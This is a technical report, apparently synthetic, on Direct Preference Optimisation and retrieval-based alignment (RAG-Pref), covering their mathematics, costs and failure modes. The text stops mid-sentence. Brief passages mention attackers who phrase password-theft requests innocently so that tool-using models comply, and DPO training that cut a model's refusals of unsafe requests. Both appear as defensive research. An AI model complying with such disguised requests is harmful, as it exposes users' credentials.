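# Direct Preference Optimisation as an offline alignment method: what it costs and how it compares with retrieval at inference time

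## Background: storing preferences in the weights or in the prompt

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. This training happens before anyone uses the model, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. Retrieval uses the same judgements without changing the weights. A retrieval system keeps the judgements in a searchable store, looks up the few that resemble each query, and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers.

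DPO and retrieval are both forms of alignment, which Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, define as ensuring that language models behave in line with human expectations, social values, legal standards and ethical principles. Most of DPO's cost comes before the first query, while retrieval is cheap to set up but adds a small cost to every response. Which method is cheaper therefore depends a good deal on how many responses the model will give.

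### From text prediction to preference pairs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, which DPO adjusts.

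Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They adjust its weights, usually billions of them, so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next in the text. The model can then continue almost any document but may not answer a question, because in ordinary text another question often follows a question.

The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Trainers collect prompts paired with good responses and continue the same next-token training on those examples, so the model learns to imitate the responses. According to Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a unit of the company's online course, most of the models people use through products like ChatGPT have undergone SFT. However, someone has to supply each good response, and the example doesn't show what would have made the response worse.

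A preference pair does carry that information, since it consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that both people and AI models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In the standard set-up, a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training normally keeps only which response was preferred and discards how strongly.

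Human labellers are one of several sources of preference data. A strong language model can also judge responses. In UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, GPT-4 rated the responses, and developers then pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. In mathematics, a program can check the answers and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. All of these sources produce data in the same format, which either DPO or retrieval can use.

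A "preferred" response was only judged better than the alternative shown. Both responses may be wrong, or both good, and Lambert notes that a model can still learn from such a pair. This does little harm in training, which relies on the comparison between the two. It matters more for retrieval, because a system that gives the model preferred responses as examples to follow may be giving it the less bad of two poor answers. Labellers' habits, such as favouring longer responses, also enter the data and reach the model through either training or retrieval.

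The older way of training on preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the labellers' judgements to train a reward model that scores responses. The language model then generates many responses, and an algorithm adjusts its weights towards higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler method, because it trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or repeated sampling.

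Many developers adopted DPO because it is simple. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. In *Lecture 6*, a 2026 talk, he adds more recent ones, including Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 from late 2025. He also says in the talk that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories can afford methods that could produce better models.

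### One pair, followed down both routes

Suppose a software company runs a support assistant, and one of its preference pairs has the prompt "How do I cancel my subscription?" The preferred response gives the steps, while the dispreferred response offers a discount without giving them.

To use this pair in DPO, the company needs access to the model's weights. It starts with two identical copies of the model, normally the version produced by SFT. Training changes one copy and keeps the other, called the reference model, frozen. The training software computes four probabilities, one for each response under each copy. It then uses a classification loss on these probabilities to adjust the first copy's weights slightly, which increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, measured against the same ratio in the reference model.

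Each pair changes the weights very little, but the company trains on thousands of pairs, perhaps several times over, and the changes add up. They also affect how the model responds to prompts that aren't in the data. The company wants this because it is trying to teach a general habit of answering the question, and the cancellation prompt is only one example. Once training ends, the company deploys the changed model and no longer needs the pairs. When a customer later types "I want to stop paying for this, where do I do that?", the model receives that message and any standing instructions the company always includes, but none of the training pairs.

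The retrieval route takes its method from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique that *Beyond Retrieval* (2025) traces to work by Lewis and colleagues on grounding a model's answers in external documents. It uses embeddings to match the customer's complaint about paying with the stored prompt about cancelling, although the two share hardly any words. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand, that a separate and usually much smaller model computes from a piece of text. This model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

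In symbols, an encoder $\phi$ turns a stored text $d_i$ into a vector $e_i = \phi(d_i)$ of $m$ numbers, and $N$ stored texts give a table of $m \times N$ numbers. This is the notation of *SEFRQO* (2025), which applies retrieval to the planning of database queries. The same encoder turns a new query $u$ into a vector $e_u$. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

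$$\text{sim}(u, d_i) = \frac{e_u \cdot e_i}{\|e_u\|\,\|e_i\|},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

A vector database stores these lists of numbers alongside the original texts and returns a query's nearest neighbours, the $k$ stored items closest to it. With a few thousand items, the software can compare the query with every one. Larger collections need an index. One popular design, Hierarchical Navigable Small World, links each vector to some of its neighbours and searches by following the links. According to *Beyond Retrieval*, its search time grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, so doubling the collection adds a roughly constant amount of work.

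*Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (2025) describes a simple example of the whole arrangement. The tutor's developers split textbooks into passages and embed them in advance. When a student asks a question, the system embeds it, fetches the $K$ closest passages, and places them in a template with the question for a small language model to answer.

The software company can do the same with preference pairs in place of textbook passages. It embeds the cancellation pair once and stores it. When the customer writes about wanting to stop paying, the system embeds that message, finds the cancellation pair among the nearest neighbours, and adds it to the prompt with an instruction on how to use it. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) introduced RAG-Pref, a method that adds both preferred and dispreferred examples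 and instructs the model to follow the former and avoid the latter. The model then processes a longer prompt with its weights unchanged. If the next query concerns a printer, the system retrieves different examples, and the cancellation pair has no influence on the answer.

DPO spreads the effect of each preference pair thinly over everything the model writes, while retrieval concentrates it on queries that resemble the pair. If the store contains nothing similar to a query, a basic nearest-neighbour search still returns $k$ examples, but they are of little use.

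### Two meanings of "online"

Writers on both methods use "online" and "offline" in different senses. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) remark in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that the two words "lack a unified definition" in this field.

Halloran calls a method "online" if it acts while the model is answering and requires no training. RAG-Pref is online in this sense, so it can be applied to an existing model without changing the weights. DPO is offline because it trains the model before deployment.

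*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "offline" and "online" differently. Both terms describe training, and they differ in where the training responses come from. The paper defines the distinction by $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates the responses. At $s = 1$, the responses always come from the current model and training is fully online. At $s = \infty$, all the responses are generated before training begins, as in ordinary offline DPO. The paper calls the values in between semi-online.

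Gao and colleagues define the terms slightly differently again. They call training online if feedback on the responses arrives during training, for instance from a reward model, and offline if the feedback comes from a stored dataset. They acknowledge that some researchers would call RLHF offline too when its reward model never changes.

A method can be online in one of the two main senses and offline in the other. Lanchantin and colleagues count DPO as online when it uses fresh responses at every step, but it is offline by Halloran's definition because it changes the weights before deployment. A finding that "online beats offline" therefore may or may not be about retrieval.

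In this report, offline alignment means changing a model's weights before deployment by training on a fixed dataset, and "DPO" refers to the offline method unless stated otherwise. On-policy training means training on responses freshly sampled from the model being trained, though Lambert notes that "on-policy" is also used more loosely for data from any recent model of the same family. Training-free alignment means steering a model while it answers, without changing its weights.

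Pan and colleagues divide training-free alignment into methods that alter the prompt, methods that alter the choice of tokens during generation, and methods that filter or revise the finished text. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) calls such work "inference-time alignment" and gives several examples that adjust the choice of tokens. Retrieval-based alignment alters the prompt. Its store may hold examples, as in RAG-Pref, or written rules, as in a system by Xu and colleagues that, according to Gao and colleagues, fetches the norms most relevant to each query.

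### The costs on each side

Five costs enter the comparison.

| Cost | DPO | Retrieval-based alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Preference pairs for training | Preference pairs or rules for the store |
| Preprocessing | Training runs, including the failed ones | Embedding the examples and building the index |
| Cost per response | Same as for the untuned model | Embedding the query, searching, and reading a longer prompt |
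| Memory | High during training, ordinary afterwards | No training memory; some extra for the index and each longer prompt |
| Updating | Further training, then renewed testing | Adding or deleting entries, then renewed testing |

Labelled data can cost far more than everything else. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with delivery over roughly six weeks, and says that many newcomers avoid the expense by using AI-generated labels or existing resources. Pan and colleagues list a reduced need for labelled data among the advantages of training-free alignment. That is fair for methods that work from a written instruction, but a system that retrieves preference pairs still needs someone to create them. If a company already owns a suitable dataset, this cost doesn't affect the comparison, because DPO and retrieval can use the same pairs.

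Memory is the training requirement that has changed most with technique. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the computer has to hold all the weights and several further numbers for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent the change to that block as the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The frozen weights can also serve as DPO's reference model, because switching off the added matrices restores the model as it was before this training.

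QLoRA goes further and compresses the frozen weights, typically from 16 bits each to 4. For a model with 14 billion weights, this reduces their storage from about 28 gigabytes to about 7, plus a small overhead. Both techniques make DPO feasible on much cheaper hardware, so any estimate of its cost must specify which one the trainer used. Both still require data and access to the weights, as Pan and colleagues observe of such techniques in general. A company that rents a closed model through an interface may be unable to run DPO on it, but it can always change the prompt.

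DPO costs more up front, while retrieval costs more per response. The break-even volume is the number of responses after which the accumulated extra cost of retrieval equals DPO's one-off cost. DPO is cheaper only above that volume, provided that the preferences stay the same. Each time they change enough to require retraining, the company pays for training again and the count of responses restarts from zero.

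## What DPO's mathematics requires of its data

RLHF and DPO both aim to train a model to write responses that people rate highly, without moving far from the model it started as. Rafailov and colleagues showed that short algebra turns this goal into a loss that a trainer can compute directly from preference pairs. The algebra also determines what kind of pairs the method needs. Two well-known objections to DPO concern what the loss leaves out and what the algebra assumes about the model.

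### From a reward to a loss

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives to that response. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights, and the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose a reward function $r(x,y)$ gives every response a score. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

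The first term is the average reward, taken over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses that the model itself writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

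The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference. Without the penalty, the model could drift to text where the reward scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

For a single prompt, dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$ over the model's responses. Now define a new distribution,

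$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. So the optimal model is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e$, about 2.7.

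This formula is exact but useless as it stands, because of $Z(x)$, the partition function. It makes the probabilities add up to 1 by summing over every response that the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling responses and adjusting the model step by step. DPO rearranges the formula to give the reward in terms of the optimal model,

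$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right],$$

and then uses the fact that preference data contain only comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, assumes that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ (the "winner" and the "loser") with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels.

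What remains is the probability of a label, written entirely in terms of the optimal model and the reference model. DPO puts the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and looks for the weights that make the labels in the dataset most probable. To write the loss compactly, give each response a log-ratio,

$$\rho_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

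which measures how much more or less likely the response has become since training began. The margin $m$ of a pair is $\beta$ times the gap between its two log-ratios, and the loss averages $-\log \sigma(m)$ over the $N$ pairs in the dataset:

$$m = \beta\left[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_i).$$

### One pair by hand

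Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, a common default, and that partway through training the preferred response has a log-ratio of $+2$ and the dispreferred one has $-3$. The preferred response is then about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the dispreferred one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, the implied probability that a labeller would choose the preferred response is about 62%, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$.

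The gradient of the loss determines how the weights change. For a single pair, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right].$$

The bracket pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how hard this pair pushes, and here it is about 0.38. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints this factor with the sign reversed, which would give 0.62.)

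At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the weight is 0.5. The pair in the example has a smaller weight than it did at first because the model has already partly learned that preference. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of $-0.5$, has a weight of 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

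*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the point from single pairs to all the responses a given response is compared with. According to the paper, a small training step raises a response's likelihood if the response truly wins more of these comparisons than the current model implies.

### What the pairs must look like

The partition function cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. Different prompts have different partition functions, and the difference between them would stay in the loss. The software company with the support assistant therefore can't pair its best chat about cancellations with its worst chat about printers. It needs at least two responses to the same message, and a larger ranked set yields several pairs. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 film review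 openings and formed all six pairs from each set, 150,000 in total.

The responses should also be close to what the reference model would write. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model writes both responses in each pair. The KL penalty in the original objective covers every response the model might give, whereas the loss contains only responses in the dataset. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays near its reference on other text. This matters less if the dataset resembles what the model writes.

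Trainers who reuse public pairs often can't meet this condition, because the responses came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues use that model as the reference when it is available. Otherwise, they first run SFT on the preferred responses alone and use the result as both the starting point and the reference. They did this for a public dataset of 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unknown large model. The extra step reduces the mismatch but adds a training run to preprocessing.

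DPO training uses the reference model's log-probabilities for the stored responses. Because the reference model is frozen, these never change, so a trainer can compute them once and save them instead of running the model throughout training. The model being trained doesn't have to generate any text, since the loss only requires the probabilities of stored responses. But if it starts to generate responses unlike any in the dataset, there are no pairs to correct it. Researchers have compared training on fixed and freshly sampled data to measure how much this harms performance.

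Most datasets also give each pair a single label. The Bradley-Terry model treats that label as one draw from a probability distribution, but the loss on a single pair keeps falling however large its margin gets. Repeated passes over the same pairs can therefore keep raising the margins long after the model has stopped learning anything useful from them.

### When both responses become less likely

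The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the worked pair, log-ratios of $-10$ and $-15$ would give the same margin, loss and weight as $+2$ and $-3$, although the preferred response would be about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model.

The training log of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a public model tuned on UltraFeedback, records such a fall. These are averages over pairs that the trainers held back for evaluation:

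| | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −245.6 | −294.6 | −322.3 | −336.4 |
| Log-probability, dispreferred | −250.6 | −336.9 | −375.8 | −404.5 |
| Margin | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 70% | 72% | 73% | 74% |

The preferred responses became far less likely during the run. The margin still grew twentyfold, so the run went well by the standard of its own loss, but only because the dispreferred responses fell further. The other columns of the log imply a $\beta$ of 0.01 and a starting log-probability near $-250$ for the preferred responses, which rose a little at first and then fell to about 86 below where it started. For a response of 300 tokens, that drop multiplies the probability of each token by about 0.75 on average. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern in a much smaller model, with 410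 million parameters.

*From r to Q* (2024), which Rafailov and Finn of the original DPO paper wrote with colleagues, argues that trainers should expect the likelihood of preferred responses to fall. Averaged over responses that the reference model writes, the log-ratio equals $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative as soon as the two models differ. If the trainer has first run SFT on the preferred responses, the reference model's own responses resemble them, so their average log-ratio has to go down. SFT, the recommended remedy for data of unknown origin, therefore makes the fall more likely. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped SFT, the log-ratios of the preferred responses stayed above zero. The paper also concedes that when the fall occurs, DPO is moving probability from all the data to responses it has extrapolated, which could cause overfitting.

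This explains why a fall can be normal, but not where the probability goes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall "likelihood displacement" and tested it on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. That was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Results were similar in models that had not gone through SFT, so SFT can't be the whole cause.

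They explain this by how a model chooses tokens. The network produces a vector for the current position, and each token has a vector of its own. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and a higher score makes the token more probable. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the position's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" is $(-2, 1)$, "Never" is $(-3, 0)$ and "Yes" is $(3, 1)$. The direction is then $(1, 1)$, and the subtraction has removed most of what the two negative answers had in common. A step of that size changes the score of "No" by $-1$, of "Never" by $-3$ and of "Yes" by $+4$. Training has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it has also made "Yes" more likely relative to both.

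For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the same analysis. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions in the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$, with higher scores for more similar pairs. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between sets. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Simple overlap in wording didn't predict the loss of probability.

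The danger appeared in practice when they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model had written its own response pairs, and for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. This complicates the advice to use responses from the reference model, because two samples from one model are often nearly the same answer, and such pairs are the most likely to cause this problem. A good pair is close to what the model would write, but its two responses clearly differ. The cancellation pair, where only one response answers the question, is therefore more promising than two slightly different sets of steps.

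The most effective remedy in that experiment was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, which prevented the drop and raised refusals. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset. Adding an SFT loss term, which directly rewards the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise reports little fall in preferred responses with an SFT term, but includes no comparison run without one.

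Pipano and colleagues instead traced part of the problem to the KL penalty. The penalty can be written as an average of $t \log t$ over the reference model's responses, where $t$ is a response's new probability divided by its old one. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1, so they can't all fall to 37% of their old values. But a dataset contains only a few of those responses, and a penalty computed on them alone is lowest when each one's probability falls to that level. Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where a response's probability is unchanged.

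They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each loss on a dataset of summaries and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' outputs with the original model's. After one, two and four passes through the data, DPO won 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7% of comparisons, while SquaredPO won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%. SquaredPO reduced the fall in the probability of preferred responses but did not eliminate it. It also left the model about as good as it was before training, so the result is better evidence against repeated passes with DPO than for SquaredPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely during DPO's first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three passes.

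How much the fall matters depends on the task. Razin and colleagues think it is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record and many responses are acceptable. It matters more in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. When a correct solution loses probability, most of that probability will therefore go to wrong ones.

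### Whether DPO reaches the optimum it aims for

The derivation found an ideal model $\pi^*$ and then substituted the trainable model for it. This loses nothing if the trainable model can match $\pi^*$ exactly. A real network usually can't, because it has a limited number of weights, so the outcome depends on how the loss weighs different kinds of mismatch. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*.

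As the derivation showed, the RLHF objective amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Ji and colleagues prove that a generalised DPO loss minimises the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. (Some papers swap the two names.) Forward KL penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the ideal model would write, so a limited model spreads its probability across all of it. Under reverse KL, the penalty is for writing what the ideal model would not, so the model can settle on one kind of good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these tendencies mode covering and mode seeking. If two very different answers are both good, a model that covers both may also give substantial probability to poor answers in between. However, the proof applies in the limit of many sampled responses per prompt,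 and ordinary DPO uses two.

Their own method, EXO, reverses the direction for each pair. Let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the model's implied chance that the preferred response wins, and let the label count as $1 - \varepsilon$ instead of a full 1, where $\varepsilon$ is small. EXO minimises

$$p \log \frac{p}{1-\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{\varepsilon},$$

while DPO with the same softened label minimises $-(1-\varepsilon)\log p - \varepsilon \log(1-p)$. Both are lowest at $p = 1 - \varepsilon$. They differ in how they compromise between pairs that the model can't fit all at once.

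On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the SFT model's 83% of the time, against 57% for DPO. Against the preferred summaries in the dataset, EXO won 55% of the time and DPO 30.5%. EXO's developers reported these results, and the gaps may depend on the set-up. Rafailov and colleagues reported a 61% win rate for DPO against human-written summaries on the same task, using a larger model and sampling less randomly.

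Later work also qualifies the theory. *f-PO* (2024) derives EXO as one of a family of losses, each using a different measure of divergence, so forward and reverse KL are not the only options. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes cases where reverse KL also fails to settle on the best answers, and adds a way to control how varied the model's output is.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) makes a related objection that bears more directly on the data. Its example is a model with three possible responses and one parameter, $\theta$, which gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the second response is best and the average reward at the start is 1.

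Suppose the labellers compare only the first response with the third. The first usually wins, so DPO increases $\theta$. But that also lowers the probability of the second response, which no pair includes. At $\beta = 2$, DPO settles at $\theta = 0.5$ and the average reward drops to 0.88. If the labellers compare only the first with the second, DPO settles at $\theta = -0.25$ and the average rises to 1.09. The result depends on which responses the labellers compare. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help in the first case, because the example already assumes unlimited, accurate data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would improve the average reward in both cases.

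The general analysis assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the model close to its reference, so its conclusions are less certain for the small values that trainers often use. Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response in the dataset to absorb the part of the reward that the model can't express. These numbers are discarded after training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% before training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from the test's own subject matter, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. Better-matched data therefore raised DPO's score by 19.5 points, compared with the 12.2 points gained by switching to AuxDPO on UltraFeedback.

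A broader comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), supports this. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 DPO variants, five times each, and found none significantly better than plain DPO. Five runs per variant is a weak test, so the top variant's lead of about 4 points might have been real. Still, changing the loss had an estimated effect of around 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 for changing the model's size. The paper recommends using plain DPO and putting the effort into better data.

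## How retrieval applies the same preferences

DPO's loss compares two responses to the same prompt. RAG-Pref splits these pairs, storing preferred and dispreferred responses separately, and the model compares whatever the search retrieves. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) first proposed it for models that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Attackers can phrase a request for stolen passwords so innocently that the model complies. Halloran retrieved examples of such requests and of harmless ones to help the model tell them apart.

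### From pairs to a prompt

Halloran (2026), in *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*, sets the method out as an algorithm. Before any query arrives, the system puts all the preferred responses $y_w$ in one store and all the dispreferred responses $y_l$ in another, and an encoder $\phi$ computes a vector for each. For a new query $u$, the system then does the following:

1. Compute the query's vector, $e_u = \phi(u)$.
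2. Rank the preferred responses by their distance from $e_u$ and keep the $k$ nearest, $S_w$.
3. Do the same with the dispreferred responses to get $S_l$.
4. Write an instruction to follow the examples in $S_w$ and avoid those in $S_l$.
5. Generate a response from $\pi(y \mid u, S_w, S_l)$, where $\pi$ is the unchanged model.

Halloran used a small public encoder and Euclidean distance. For vectors of length 1, this ranks examples the same way as cosine similarity, because $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$. The security tests used $k = 2$ and the general benchmarks used $k = 8$, so each prompt gained 4 or 16 examples. The software also split long texts into chunks before storing them, so an "example" may be only a fragment of a response.

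Suppose the software company has three preference pairs and a customer writes, "I want to stop paying for this, where do I do that?" With invented distances from the customer's message, the two stores might look like this:

| Topic | Preferred response | Distance | Dispreferred response | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | "Open Settings, choose Billing and select Cancel plan." | 0.7 | "Before you go, how about 30% off?" | 1.0 |
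| Refunds | "Request a refund on the Billing page within 30 days." | 0.9 | "Payments can be complicated, so please see our terms." | 0.8 |
| Printing | "Turn the printer off and on again." | 1.4 | "Our premium plan has more print options." | 1.2 |

At $k = 1$, the system retrieves the preferred response about cancelling and the dispreferred one about refunds. In outline, the model then receives:

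- **Instruction:** stay as close as possible to the preferred examples, and don't respond in the manner of the dispreferred ones.
- **Preferred examples:** "Open Settings, choose Billing and select Cancel plan."
- **Dispreferred examples:** "Payments can be complicated, so please see our terms."
- **Query:** "I want to stop paying for this, where do I do that?"

The two retrieved responses come from different pairs because the system searches each store separately. RAG-Pref therefore doesn't need pairs. The company can store its best chat about cancellations and its worst chat about printers, which DPO couldn't use as a pair because the partition functions wouldn't cancel. But the model loses the close comparison that a pair provides. It also receives the responses without the questions they answered, so a stored response such as "Yes, from the second menu" would be of very little use.

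Because the model is instructed to stay close to the preferred examples, it may also imitate a stored answer that is out of date.

If the model has already gone through DPO on the same data, the store contains nothing new to it. Halloran describes retrieval in this case as reminding the model, when it answers, of what it learned in training.

### What the search can miss

Nearest-neighbour search selects stored examples by topic, but a preference such as answering the question first applies to every topic. When a customer raises a new subject, topic similarity doesn't indicate which stored examples best illustrate that preference.

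*From Volume to Value* (2026) addresses a related problem in retrieval for individual users, where the query on its own may say little about what the user likes. The method finds the stored preference closest to the query, with vector $e_p$, and searches with a combination of the two:

$$\tilde{e}_u = \frac{e_u + e_p}{\|e_u + e_p\|}.$$

If a vegetarian asks for somewhere to eat in Lyon, for example, the combined vector lies closer to texts about vegetarian restaurants. RAG-Pref searches with the query alone.

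Good and bad examples may not need to be similar to the query. *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (2024) put such examples in prompts before RAG-Pref did, though its main method did not use RAG-Pref's two searches. It reported no significant improvement from choosing examples by similarity to the query rather than at random. If that holds more widely, a company could write one fixed set of examples and skip the search.

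Without the dispreferred store, step 3 disappears, the instruction loses its second half, and RAG-Pref becomes ordinary retrieval. Halloran ran this version for comparison, with the same preferred store and $k$. The comparison shows what the dispreferred examples add in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contrast, since RAG-Pref's prompts contain twice as many examples. Ordinary retrieval with $2k$ preferred examples would have been a useful third condition.

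### OPAD changes the probabilities instead

RAG-Pref changes the model's input but not how the model selects tokens. In *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed OPAD, a training-free method that changes token selection. OPAD uses a written principle $c$ instead of preference pairs, such as an instruction to act as an experienced researcher, and amplifies the difference the principle makes to the model's next token.

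For each candidate token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ already written, OPAD computes a reward and uses it to adjust the token's probability:

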